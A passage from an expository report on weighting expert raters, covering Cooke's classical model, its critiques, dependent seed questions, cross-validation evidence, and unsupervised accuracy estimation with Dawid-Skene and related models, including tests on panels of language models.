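An expert's weight is proportional to statistical accuracy times informativeness, provided that statistical accuracy reaches a cut-off. Below the cut-off, the weight is zero. If F's and G's ranges were equally wide on every question, their results would be:

| | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight without a cut-off | Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 |
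|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.303 | 99.3% | 100% |
| G | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.002 | 0.7% | 0% |

G's ranges are half as wide as F's, but this hardly helps. To match F's product, G would need an informativeness of about 168, and the highest among the 322 experts was 3.81. Cooke intended statistical accuracy to dominate, so that nobody could gain influence by being confidently wrong.

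With so few seeds, though, the same dominance can give more weight to an expert who was just lucky. A pharmacist with F's wide ranges and counts of (1, 4, 4, 1) would have a product of 0.46, while one with G's narrow ranges and counts of (1, 4, 3, 2) would have a product of 0.36. The second would get less weight despite being twice as precise and missing only one more of the ten true values.

The theory requires a cut-off but does not determine its value. According to Cooke's *Response to discussants* (2008), the statistician Simon French suggested choosing the value that gives the best combined forecast. The analyst scores the combined forecast on the seeds as if it came from another expert. The analyst then raises the cut-off step by step, dropping the expert with the lowest statistical accuracy each time, and keeps the version with the highest product. For F and G, the only versions are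 F alone and F with G weighted at 0.7%, so G has practically no influence either way.

An analyst could instead choose whatever weights give the combined forecast the best score, but the results can look arbitrary. In the office-rent panel that Cooke and Goossens describe, combining portfolio managers 1 and 3 would have scored better than manager 1 alone or managers 1 and 2 together. But manager 3's statistical accuracy was 0.02 and manager 2's was 0.15, so any cut-off that admitted manager 3 would also have admitted manager 2. Manager 1 therefore received all the weight. One expert received all the weight in 15 of the 45 panels.

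Hanea and Nane stress that an expert with zero weight may still be valuable. The remaining experts have often already contributed the same knowledge, and everyone's answers help set the range used to measure informativeness. This argument is reasonable for a good expert who narrowly misses the cut, but it applies much less to G, whose ranges were wrong.

The last step is to combine the experts' probability distributions, using a weighted average:

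combined probability = w₁ × expert 1's probability + w₂ × expert 2's probability + …

The analyst can calculate the weights in several ways. Global weights use each expert's average informativeness over the seed questions, so they stay the same for every question. Item weights use the expert's informativeness on the question at hand, so an expert who gives a wider range on an unfamiliar question gets less weight on it.

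Suppose pharmacist H has the same two seed scores as F, so global weights give each of them 50%. On a real question about a drug F hardly knows, F answers 10, 35 and 90, while H answers 40, 50 and 60. F's informativeness on this question is 0.10 and H's is 1.15, so item weights give F 8% and H 92%. F gives a 30% chance that more than 60% of patients stopped, and H gives a 5% chance. The combined probability is 17% with global weights and 7% with item weights.

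Item weights suit specialists with uneven knowledge, if they can tell which questions they know less about. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, reports anecdotal evidence that item weights improve on global weights as experts get more training in stating probabilities.

Both kinds of weight also have an unoptimised version, which sets the cut-off to zero and gives every expert some weight. The volcanologist Willy Aspinall, who has run many of these panels, prefers a cut-off low enough to keep every expert. Cooke calls this inconsistent with the theory but concedes that it has worked well in practice.

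### Do the weights reward honesty?

Experts who know how the scoring works might try to exploit it. A proper scoring rule prevents this by giving them their best expected score when they report what they believe. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the model's weights give experts an incentive to report their beliefs honestly on each question.

They do not, because statistical accuracy depends only on the total in each bin. Suppose F has answered nine questions and then realises the ranges were too wide. All nine true values are sure to fall inside them, five below the median and four above. If the tenth true value also falls inside, F's counts will be at best (0, 5, 5, 0), for a score of 0.55. F can raise the score to 0.68 by deliberately setting the tenth range far too low, which changes the counts to (0, 5, 4, 1).

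Cooke replies that the model is meant to reward honesty over a whole set of answers. In the long run, experts get their highest expected weight only by giving the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles they actually believe. Mathematicians call a score with this property asymptotically strictly proper. If F's ranges are too wide, the lasting remedy is to narrow all of them, which also raises informativeness.

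Cooke also argues that rewarding individual answers and producing a good combined forecast are different goals. He imagines two forecasters who each give 1,000 forecasts of rain, 100 at each of ten probabilities from 5% to 95%. For the first, it rains on 5% of the days forecast at 5%, 15% of those forecast at 15%, and so on. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. Under the quadratic score, a standard proper scoring rule on which higher is better, the first forecaster gets 0.665 with perfect probabilities, and the second gets 0.835 with badly wrong ones.

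The example shows that a proper score for single answers can favour a poorly calibrated forecaster, but that forecaster also knew exactly which days would be wet. Their forecasts were right every time when read as yes-or-no predictions, while the perfectly calibrated forecaster's were right 75% of the time. A developer who needs verdicts would probably prefer the poorly calibrated forecaster, whom Cooke's model would penalise.

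Clemen's point therefore holds for any single question, and ten or twenty seed questions are too few to count as a long run. But the danger in practice is probably small, because F's trick works only for someone who already knows roughly where the true values lie. With so few questions, chance affects scores much more than the trick does.

### Seeds that share a cause

The chi-squared test and Cooke's proof about honesty both assume the seeds are independent, but a single cause often affects several seeds. Suppose the ten trials in the pharmacists' test all ran in the same year, and a news story about side effects led patients in every trial to stop taking their drugs. The true values would then be higher than any pharmacist could reasonably have expected. Pharmacist J, whose ranges were sound, would get counts of (0, 2, 5, 3) and a statistical accuracy of 0.036. A cut-off of 0.05 would exclude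 J because the test counted one unexpected event several times.

*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows how much this matters and how to correct for it. The correction uses the design effect, which is the number of seeds divided by the number of independent seeds that would carry the same information. The simplest version divides T by the design effect before looking up the p-value. If J's ten seeds carried only as much information as five independent ones, the design effect would be 2, T would fall from 8.6 to 4.3, and J's score would rise to 0.23. Software for the classical model has long included a setting that makes this adjustment, but nobody had given a statistical reason for choosing a particular value.

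Adding more seeds of the same kind helps only up to a point. If every pair of seeds has at least some minimum correlation, measured after allowing for what the expert already knows, Calleo shows that there is a ceiling:

effective number of seeds < 3.684 ÷ minimum correlation

With a minimum correlation of 0.25, even a thousand seeds would be worth no more than about 15 independent ones.

Calleo also simulated experts whose ranges were correct and counted how often they scored below 0.05, which should happen 5% of the time. With independent seeds, the rate was between 2.9% and 6.1%. With the strongest dependence in the simulations, the results were:

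| Seeds | Worth about this many independent seeds | Good experts below 0.05, usual score | Good experts below 0.05, corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 14% | 9% |
| 30 | 10 | 39% | 11% |
| 50 | 11 | 57% | 13% |
| 100 | 13 | 68% | 9% |

More seeds make the problem worse, because the usual test counts each repetition of the same surprise as new evidence against the expert. The 68% is an extreme case. The median study among the 45 that Calleo reanalysed had ten seeds, and with that many a panel would still wrongly fail about 14% of good experts.

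Real panels use related seeds. The 16 seeds in the office-rent study were quarterly rent indices for four Dutch cities, and only four of the 16 turned out to be above the median of the equally weighted forecast. Calleo estimated the dependence in three other studies. The 21 seeds on political violence were equivalent to about 11 independent ones, the 18 on terrorism and conflict to about 13, and the 20 on oil and economic growth to about 11. These estimates are rough. Under other reasonable assumptions about which seeds are related, the 21 seeds on political violence could be equivalent to anywhere from 8 to 15 independent ones.

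The correction can raise an individual expert's score from below 0.05 to above it. In the oil study, the score of the expert who had received all the weight rose from 0.011 to 0.107, and it stayed above 0.05 under every set of assumptions Calleo tried. In the terrorism study, another expert's score rose from 0.015 to 0.079, but it was below 0.05 under some of the alternative assumptions. None of the corrections made a poorly calibrated panel well calibrated.

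Some of this uncertainty is unavoidable, because when most true values come out higher than the experts expected, one set of answers isn't enough to tell whether something unusual happened or the experts share a bias. Past data on how the quantities vary together would help, as would drawing the seed questions from unrelated drugs, hospitals and years. A developer could also record these details for each question so that an analyst can later estimate the dependence.

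The correction may not improve the combined forecast. When Calleo simulated panels of eight experts with 20 strongly related seeds, the corrected weights did slightly worse on new questions than the usual ones. The usual score penalized every expert too much, but it still penalized those with the worst ranges most, and losing a good expert did little harm if a better-informed one remained. A developer who only wants weights may gain little from the correction. It matters more to a developer who dismisses raters for scoring below 0.05, because with related seeds that rule can reject far more good raters than the 5% it implies.

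## Whether test performance carries over to the real questions

A developer who weights pharmacists by their answers to seed questions assumes that those who did well on the seed questions will also do well on the real ones. This assumption holds only if skill persists from one question to the next, the seed questions test the same skill as the real ones, and there are enough seed questions to tell skilled raters from lucky ones.

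Researchers seldom get the answers to the real questions, so they have mostly relied on cross-validation instead. They calculate the weights from some of the seeds and test the weighted forecast on the others. This can show whether skill lasts and whether there are enough seeds to measure it, but not whether the seeds resemble the real questions, because the questions held back for testing are also seeds.

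### The dispute over cross-validation

Clemen raised the issue in 2008, in the same comment that questioned the classical model's incentives. He removed one seed at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and used them to predict the missing one. He did this for 14 studies, not chosen at random, and performance weights beat equal weights in nine. Coin flips would do at least that well about one time in five. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng then ran similar tests on more studies. In 2008 they found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but in 2009 they found none across 40. This reversal is hard to interpret because some of their figures differ greatly from those in the original studies, as Colson and Cooke point out in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017).

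Cooke objected that leaving out one seed at a time is biased against performance weights. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, illustrates this with a coin. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%, and each expert's weight is proportional to the probability they gave to the tosses that occurred. After five heads and five tails, the experts have equal weights, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the other nine tosses favour the first expert by four to one:

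combined probability of heads = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The missing toss was a tail, and this forecast gave tails a probability of 0.32. If a head is removed instead, the forecast gives heads a probability of 0.32. Over all ten tosses, the likelihood is 0.32¹⁰ with performance weights, about 1% of the 0.5¹⁰ with equal weights.

Cooke is right that the leave-one-out test is biased, because a new toss would land the favoured way half the time, but the removed toss never does. However, the example also shows how much the weights can depend on a single observation. In a real panel with 23 seeds, one expert's weight ranged from 41% to 100% depending on which seed was removed. This sensitivity is a reason to distrust the weights as well as the leave-one-out test.

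Later tests held back several seeds at once. Colson and Cooke took 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, with 7 to 17 seeds each. When they scored the forecasts on the same seeds used to set the weights, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 studies. They then calculated the weights from 80% of the seeds and scored the forecasts on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights still beat equal weights in 26 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. But the typical ratio of the performance-weighted score to the equal-weighted score fell from 3.4 to 1.4.

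Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the analysis to 49 studies, including those 33, and performance weights did better in 42. They also warn against reading too much into any one set of weights. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seeds, they held back three seeds at a time. Eight experts received some weight on at least one split, and seven of those eight received no weight on some splits and all of it on others. The results therefore support performance weighting as a general practice much more than they support the particular weights in one study, and they give a developer little justification for dismissing a particular rater based on ten seeds.

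### Narrower ranges and smaller errors

The score in these comparisons is statistical accuracy times informativeness. The classical model sets its weights to maximise this same score, which makes the result less surprising. On the seeds that Colson and Cooke held back, the performance-weighted forecasts had only about 75% of the statistical accuracy of the equally weighted ones but about twice the informativeness. The product of these ratios is 1.5, close to the overall ratio of 1.4, so the advantage came entirely from narrower ranges.

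This is often a good trade. In the 49 studies, statistical accuracy on the held-back seeds averaged 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.5. Doubling informativeness roughly halves the width of the ranges. But a developer who mainly worries about a result far outside the stated range might reasonably prefer equal weights.

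Clemen suggested also testing how close the combined median comes to the true value, which the weights are not designed to optimize. Justin Eggstaff and two colleagues ran this test on older studies, and Colson and Cooke report that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million held-back predictions. Those predictions come from every possible split of 62 studies, so they reuse the same answers many times, but the result is still encouraging.

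Cooke and colleagues also measured the size of the errors. Their benchmark was the simple average of the experts' medians, which a few extreme guesses can badly distort. In one panel, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533 and the true number was 200. Combining the experts' whole distributions first, and then taking the median, gave an answer close to 200 with either kind of weights. Over 570 predictions, the typical errors were:

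| Method | Error relative to the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Average of the experts' medians | 100% |
| Median of the equally weighted distribution | 68% |
| Median of the performance-weighted distribution | 61% |

Cooke and colleagues describe these as improvements of 46% and 65% because the benchmark's errors were 1.46 and 1.65 times as large. Measured as reductions from the benchmark, which is more usual, the errors fell by 32% and 39%. Most of the gain came from asking for ranges and combining them properly. Performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%, and even that figure may be too high, since the comparison seems to use the same seed questions that set the weights.

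### Lasting differences or luck

Cross-validation is a weak test of whether skill lasts, because it divides an already small number of seeds. Cooke and colleagues therefore also tested the "random expert hypothesis", which is that experts' scores differ only because of passing influences, such as fatigue, distraction or a lucky choice of questions. If so, it shouldn't matter who gave which answer. For each seed, they randomly reassigned the experts' answers, so that each "scrambled expert" had a mixture of the panel's answers. They repeated this 1,000 times and compared the real panel's scores with the scrambled ones.

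When bad answers come mostly from the same people, the real panel has a higher average score than the scrambled ones. Suppose two pharmacists answer ten seed questions, and two true values fall outside the first pharmacist's ranges and six outside the second's. If misses are split evenly between the low and high ends, their statistical accuracy scores are 0.83 and 0.002, which average 0.42. If scrambling happens to give each of them four misses, both score 0.10.

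The real panel's average statistical accuracy was above the median of its scrambled versions in 42 of the 49 studies. It was above their 95th percentile in 20 studies, compared with the two or three expected from luck alone. So in many panels some experts really were better than others. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck might explain the differences in about a fifth of panels, because the 49 p-values add up to 10.64. But p-values for panels whose differences came only from luck would average 0.5, so the total is compatible with as many as 21 such panels.

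The test also does not show how long the differences last or what causes them. An expert who was ill on the day might do badly on every seed and look permanently unskilled. The score depends on how often true values fall inside the ranges, so a lasting difference may just be a habit of giving ranges that are too narrow. That habit could well carry over from one drug to another even if knowledge of the drugs does not.

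### One case predicts the next poorly

Knowledge seems to carry over much less reliably. In the 1970s, Arthur Elstein and other researchers tried to find the reasoning process that made someone an expert by watching doctors and students think aloud as they examined simulated patients. According to *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, students and experts used the same process, and performance on one case did not predict performance on another. Medical educators call this second finding case specificity. *Clinical Reasoning*, a review of the field, calls it the most reproducible result in the research and notes that doctors are inconsistent even across cases with the same diagnosis. Correlations between cases are typically 0.1 to 0.3, according to *Effectiveness of SNAPPS for improving clinical reasoning in postgraduates*, a trial of a teaching technique.

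A doctor's performance may be inconsistent even within a single case. For example, a doctor might make the right diagnosis and then choose the wrong drug. Geoffrey Norman and colleagues found in 2006 that roughly 80% of the error variance in a clinical test was between questions about the same case. *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students*, a study from Korea, found a similar pattern, with differences between cases explaining at most about 2% of the variance and individual items within cases explaining most of it.

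A panel on the American steel industry shows how weights based on test performance can mislead. In *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) gave eight experts nine seeds and used Cooke's method to assign each expert one weight for all 23 real questions. The top expert, who received about 30% of the weight, said that less than half of pig iron goes into basic oxygen furnaces, which turn it into steel. The other seven said more than half, and later data supported them, but the combined forecast was nearly flat. Dong and colleagues suggest that someone can be an authority on steel recycling and know relatively little about making steel from ore. Separate weights for each area would help but would require separate seeds.

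### How many seeds, and from where

Case specificity makes it possible to estimate how many seeds a developer needs. If any two cases have the same correlation r, a standard formula gives the reliability of a rater's average score over n cases:

reliability = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between raters. High-stakes examinations commonly aim for 0.8.

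| Correlation between cases | Reliability with 10 cases | Cases needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 36 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 10 |

Results from a real examination agree with these figures. *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine* (2024) studied a test in which two examiners watch each candidate assess two patients. The test's reliability was 0.42, and reaching 0.8 would take 11 patients. The examiners accounted for only 3.5% of the variance in scores, so adding examiners would hardly help. Established specialists may need more cases than trainees, because if their abilities are more alike, a larger share of the differences in their scores will be noise.

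Having few seed questions is a problem for range estimates too. Cooke compared a perfectly calibrated expert with a badly overconfident one, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. He calculated that the overconfident expert would get the higher statistical accuracy score 24% of the time with five seed questions and 14% of the time with ten. If the overconfident expert's ranges contain the truth 80% of the time, even 50 seed questions are too few to tell the two apart reliably.

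The seeds should also cover topics in about the same proportions as the real work. If half of a pharmacist's real questions are about cancer drugs and a fifth are about children's doses, about the same shares of the seeds should be too. The pharmacist's average score on the seeds then estimates how well they will do on the whole job, but it doesn't justify trusting them more on children's doses in particular. Separate weights for three areas, with 16 cases in each, would take 48 cases per rater, and specialists' time is expensive. A developer who can't afford this could give each rater one overall weight and keep the raters' weights fairly close to equal.

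### From numerical estimates to verdicts

In the studies that supported performance weights, experts estimated quantities. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* that this evidence does not cover probabilities of events. It applies even less to the plain verdicts that AI developers mostly buy.

A plain verdict contains little information about the rater. Suppose one rater picks the better answer 80% of the time and another 70%, and their errors are independent. On ten seeds, the weaker rater scores higher 22% of the time and ties 18% of the time. Even on 100 seeds, the weaker rater scores higher about 4% of the time. Asking for a probability with each verdict would help, because the developer could then distinguish a confident mistake from a hesitant one.

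The seeds would also have to change. Each should be a pair of model answers, or an answer and a criterion, with a verdict that can be settled by fact. A developer can make such seeds by planting a known error in a correct answer, though planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones models make naturally. To estimate both rows of a confusion matrix, the developer also needs enough seeds of each kind. If only five of 50 seed answers are unsafe, a rater who misses one of them has an estimated detection rate of 80%, but the true rate could easily be 50% or 95%.

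With a rubric, a rater gives many verdicts on one answer, so rubrics may be an easy way to get more seeds. The finding that most inconsistency lies within cases gives this some support. But a rater who misreads the answer may get several criteria wrong at once, so 20 criteria on one answer are probably worth less than 20 spread over several.

One of the closest tests with human experts comes from repliCATS, a project led by the University of Melbourne in which groups predict whether published social science findings will replicate. Hanea and colleagues studied a 2019 workshop where 25 participants, mostly students and early-career researchers, judged 25 findings that other teams had already tried to replicate. Participants could take a quiz on statistics and research methods beforehand. Hanea's team weighted the predictions by quiz score and compared this method with 20 other ways of combining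 them.

The methods performed similarly, and Hanea and colleagues concluded that the results might not justify the extra work of a quiz. A separate analysis had found only a weak correlation between quiz scores and accuracy. One of the best methods used no information about individuals. It averaged everyone's probabilities and pushed the result towards 0% or 100%, although the team had used the same data to choose how far to push it. This isn't strong evidence against seed questions, because the quiz tested background knowledge rather than the ability to predict replications. The study could also have missed a modest benefit because it included only 25 findings.

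Later results confirm that such groups can predict replications, but they don't show that quiz weights help. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* (2023) reports that repliCATS predictions were right 84% of the time in a validation study. For the much larger programme that followed, the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports 76% on the best-performing measure. About half of the 164 papers tested in that programme replicated, so 76% is well above guessing. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science* (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between beginners and more experienced participants.

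### Panels of language models

Language models can answer hundreds of seeds, which makes them convenient for testing weighting on right-or-wrong questions. In July 2026, *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* tested it on multiple-choice questions. The paper calls its method Cooke weighting but replaces the classical model's two scores with a simpler one. Each language model gives a probability for every option, and its weight in a subject is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers on that subject's seeds. A model that typically gives the correct answer a probability of 80% therefore gets twice the weight of one that gives it 40%.

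The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU-Pro. In the last two rows, the researchers added five artificial experts to three real models. Some of the artificial experts were "specialists" that were reliable only in their own subject, and others were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics.

| Panel | Equal weights | One weight per model | Separate weights by subject |
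|---|---|---|---|
| Three strong models | 86.0 | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| Seven models of mixed quality | 83.8 | 87.0 | 87.8 |
| Three models and five specialists | 92.6 | 89.4 | 94.2 |
| Three models and five experts wrong about economics (economics questions only) | 67.4 | 84.7 | 88.9 |

Weights mattered little when the models were about equally good. On MMLU, an easier test, a simple majority vote did slightly better than subject weights for the three strong models. In the mixed panel, weighting by subject gained four percentage points over equal weights, but the best single model scored 88.0%. A developer could have done just as well by using the seed questions to pick that model.

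In the panel with specialists, one overall weight per model did worse than equal weights. It gave the specialists too little influence in the subjects they knew. Similarly, the weights in the steel panel gave the top expert too much influence on a subject that expert apparently didn't know. Separate weights for each subject avoided this problem, but the conditions were unusually favourable because the researchers drew the seed questions and the test questions at random from the same subjects. They warn that the weights may not generalise if the seed questions don't match the real ones.

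## Inferring accuracy from who agrees with whom

Seed questions need known answers, which are scarce in some specialist fields. But raters' labels also contain information about who is accurate. If two pharmacists work separately and agree much more often than they would by guessing, the most likely reason is that both are often right, and a third who agrees with neither may well be guessing. Statisticians have used this idea to estimate every rater's accuracy without known answers. Their methods depend on an assumption about how raters' errors are related, and can rank the best specialist last when that assumption is wrong.

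### The Dawid-Skene model

In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the method that most later ones build on. Their example was a group of anaesthetists who had assessed the same patients before surgery. The model assumes that each case has one true class, which nobody observes, and that each rater has a fixed confusion matrix. It also assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the true class is fixed, one rater's errors don't help predict another's.

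If the analyst knew the true classes, filling in the confusion matrices would just be a matter of counting. If the analyst knew the matrices, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each class for every case. The analyst knows neither, and so alternates between the two calculations. This procedure is called expectation-maximisation, or EM:

1. Guess the true class of each case, usually from the majority vote.
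2. Treat the guesses as correct and count how often each rater gave each label to each class. This gives a confusion matrix for every rater and the share of cases in each class.
3. Use those figures to recalculate the probability of each class for every case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

The calculation in step 3 is:

probability of a class ∝ share of cases in that class × each rater's probability of giving their label to that class

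Take the two pharmacists from the confusion matrix at the start. A catches 90% of unsafe answers but wrongly flags 30% of safe ones, while B catches 60% and wrongly flags 5%. Suppose that these are the current estimates, that 20% of answers are unsafe, and that A calls an answer unsafe while B calls it safe:

unsafe: 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.072

safe: 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.228

The probability that the answer is unsafe is 0.072 ÷ (0.072 + 0.228), or 24%. If B had flagged the answer instead of A, the probability would be 30%, because B raises so few false alarms. In the next round of step 2, the answer counts as 0.24 of an unsafe answer and 0.76 of a safe one in both pharmacists' tables. A third pharmacist would add one more factor to each line.

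A full confusion matrix needs a lot of data. With K possible labels, the model estimates K × (K − 1) probabilities per rater, which is two for a yes-or-no question but 20 for a five-point scale. A specialist who has rated 200 answers on that scale has supplied only ten labels per probability. Analysts therefore often use a "one-coin" version, which gives each rater a single accuracy for all classes. (Other versions estimate the raters' accuracy while training the AI model on their labels.)

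### Why three raters can be enough

It may seem odd that labels alone can reveal anyone's accuracy, but the simplest case needs only a little algebra. Suppose that half the cases are "yes" and half "no", that each rater is equally accurate on both, and that their errors are conditionally independent. For each rater, define:

a = 2 × accuracy − 1

This is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one who guesses. The correlation between two raters' labels is then the product of their a values. With three raters there are three correlations:

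c₁₂ = a₁ × a₂, c₁₃ = a₁ × a₃, c₂₃ = a₂ × a₃

Multiplying the two correlations that involve rater 1 gives a₁² × a₂ × a₃, and dividing by c₂₃ leaves a₁². So:

a₁ = √(c₁₂ × c₁₃ ÷ c₂₃)

If three raters' accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, their a values are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and the correlations are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. An analyst who sees only the correlations can calculate the first rater's a value as √(0.48 × 0.16 ÷ 0.12) = 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.9. Two raters would not be enough, because a single correlation of 0.48 could come from raters with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, or from two with accuracies of about 0.85.

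Counting how often each rater agrees with the majority would give 88%, 86% and 70%. This overstates the weakest rater's accuracy, because that rater's own vote helps form the majority, and it hides most of the gap between the other two. If EM starts from these figures, the estimates move to about 86%, 84% and 63% after one round and slowly approach 90%, 80% and 60% over many more.

One limitation of the formula, even when its assumptions hold, is that its square root can be positive or negative. Raters who are 10%, 20% and 40% accurate would produce the same correlations as raters who are 90%, 80% and 60% accurate, so the analyst has to assume that most raters are better than chance. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* that this ambiguity disappears when there are three or more possible answers, provided that raters who are wrong are equally likely to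 choose any of the wrong answers. This condition is doubtful for specialists, who tend to make the same plausible mistake.

The other limitation is noise. With 100 cases, each of these correlations has a standard error of about 0.1. If c₂₃ came out at 0.22 instead of 0.12, the estimate of rater 1's accuracy would fall from 90% to 80%. If it came out at 0.02, a₁ would be 1.96, which is impossible. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take about 2,500 cases. The problem is less severe when all three raters are accurate, because the formula doesn't then divide by a number close to zero.

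### Difficulty, shared beliefs and resemblance

The basic model treats all cases of a class as equally hard. A pharmacist who gets the hardest cases will therefore look worse than one who gets easy ones. GLAD, a model that Jacob Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, gives each rater an ability and each case an easiness:

probability of a correct label = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−ability × easiness))

A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on a case with an easiness of 1, but only 55% of the time if the easiness is 0.1.

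Differences in case difficulty can bias the three-rater formula's estimates even if all raters see the same cases. If three pharmacists get every easy case right and 60% of hard ones, and half the cases are hard, each is 80% accurate overall. The correlation between their labels is 1 on the easy cases and 0.04 on the hard ones, which averages 0.52, so the formula estimates their accuracy at 86%. GLAD can correct for this if each case has enough labels to estimate its difficulty. But easiness in GLAD is never negative, so the model can't represent a case that most competent specialists get wrong.

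In 1986 Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder introduced a similar method in anthropology, cultural consensus theory, to estimate what a community believes when the researcher doesn't know. Researchers infer each person's "cultural competence" from how often they agree with others, then give more competent people more weight. Before doing this, they check that the answers follow a single shared pattern. A common rule of thumb is that the main pattern should be at least three times as strong as the next one, though later work suggests a higher threshold.

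In this theory, the correct answer is by definition the one the community shares. If a whole generation of pharmacists had learned an outdated dose limit, the calculation would correctly identify that limit as their shared belief and give the highest competence scores to those who apply it most faithfully. A developer who used the same calculation to find out which doses are safe would get the wrong limit and the wrong competence scores.

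How often a rater agrees with others can indicate accuracy even without a model. Ralf Kurvers and colleagues reported in 2019 that people whose decisions were more similar to others' tended to be more accurate, both among doctors diagnosing breast and skin cancer and in geopolitical forecasting and general knowledge questions. The algebra above explains why. If the others are better than chance on average and errors are independent, a more accurate rater will agree with them more often. However, the size of the differences in agreement can be misleading. The raters who are 90%, 80% and 60% accurate agree with the other two 66%, 65% and 57% of the time on average, which ranks them correctly but barely separates the best two.

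### Tests on simulated raters and language models

A simulation of a labelling team compared the Dawid-Skene model with a simpler way of rewarding agreement. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes a trust score used in a working system for price statistics. Every rater starts with a weight of 1, which rises by 0.1 when they agree with the weighted vote and falls by 0.1 when they don't, within limits of 0 and 2.

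The simulated team had five experts with accuracies of 85% to 97%, five mediocre raters at 58% to 72%, and two bad ones at 35% to 50%. They labelled 1,500 yes-or-no items, with these results:

| Votes per item | Median final weight, experts | Median final weight, mediocre raters | Median final weight, bad raters | Trust score's gain over majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | None |
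| 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 | Under 1 point |
| 7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | About 2 points |

The cap explains why experts and mediocre raters ended up with the same weight. A rater who agrees with the vote 60% of the time gains 0.02 per item on average and reaches the cap after about 50 items, while one who agrees 80% of the time reaches it after about 17. With three votes per item, each rater labels about 375 items, so both spend most of the project at the cap. The score can be used to identify raters who disagree with the vote more often than they agree, but not to distinguish good raters from passable ones.

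The Dawid-Skene model recovered the true labels six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote did. Its advantage was 3.0 to 3.5 points without the two bad raters, and 8.7 to 10.8 points when raters missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms, as pharmacist B does. These conditions favoured the model because the simulated raters made their errors independently.

Rozza and colleagues tested the one-coin version on real errors, though from language models rather than people. They used nine small models whose accuracy ranged from 24% to 75%, and 1,560 questions on school subjects, arithmetic, science and common sense. In each of ten runs, they estimated the models' accuracy from half of the questions and tested the weighted answers on the other half. For comparison, they also calculated weights from the known answers. The percentages of correct answers were:

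| What each model contributed | Equal weights | Weights from known answers | Weights from agreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 63.0 | 73.0 | 72.3 |
| Its most common answer in eight attempts | 63.1 | 73.4 | 74.7 |
| The share of eight attempts that gave each answer | 71.4 | 76.2 | 76.9 |

Weights inferred from agreement did about as well as weights based on known answers. The agreement weights helped most on the third of questions where the correct answer was not the most popular one. Majority vote got 6% of those right, while the agreement weights, using the shares of eight attempts, got 56%. A minority answer can win under this method if the people who give it agree with others on most other questions.

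The benefit would probably be smaller for a panel of specialists, because a team of licensed pharmacists is unlikely to include anyone as weak as the worst of these models. Panel size also mattered. When Rozza and colleagues repeated the test on every possible group of three, five and seven models, using the shares of eight attempts, agreement weights beat equal weights in 79% of the groups of three, 98% of the groups of five and all the groups of seven. Agreement weights are therefore much safer with five or more raters, although three may be enough for the algebra.

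EM can also settle on a badly wrong solution. When all nine models gave one answer each, the researchers found a solution that fitted the answers better than the one they used, but it rated the strongest models lowest and got about 9% of questions right. They avoided it by starting every model at 60% accuracy, whereas 56 of 200 random starts led to it. A failure this large can be detected without known answers, because the answers EM picks rarely match the most popular ones.

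Even the good solutions were far too confident. With the shares of eight attempts, the method gave its chosen answers an average probability of 99%, but only 77% of them were right. Two other methods that infer accuracy without known answers ranked the models almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between estimated and true accuracy. But they overestimated every model's accuracy, by an average of 10 percentage points for one method and 14 for the other. A developer could therefore use such estimates to rank raters, but not to check whether a rater meets a 90% standard.

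Many judgments are matters of degree, such as how clear an explanation is. The Dawid-Skene model treats a score of 4 out of 5 as a class of its own, unrelated to 3 or 5. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, proposes a model in which quality varies continuously:

probability of a score of k or higher = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(threshold for k − discrimination × quality))

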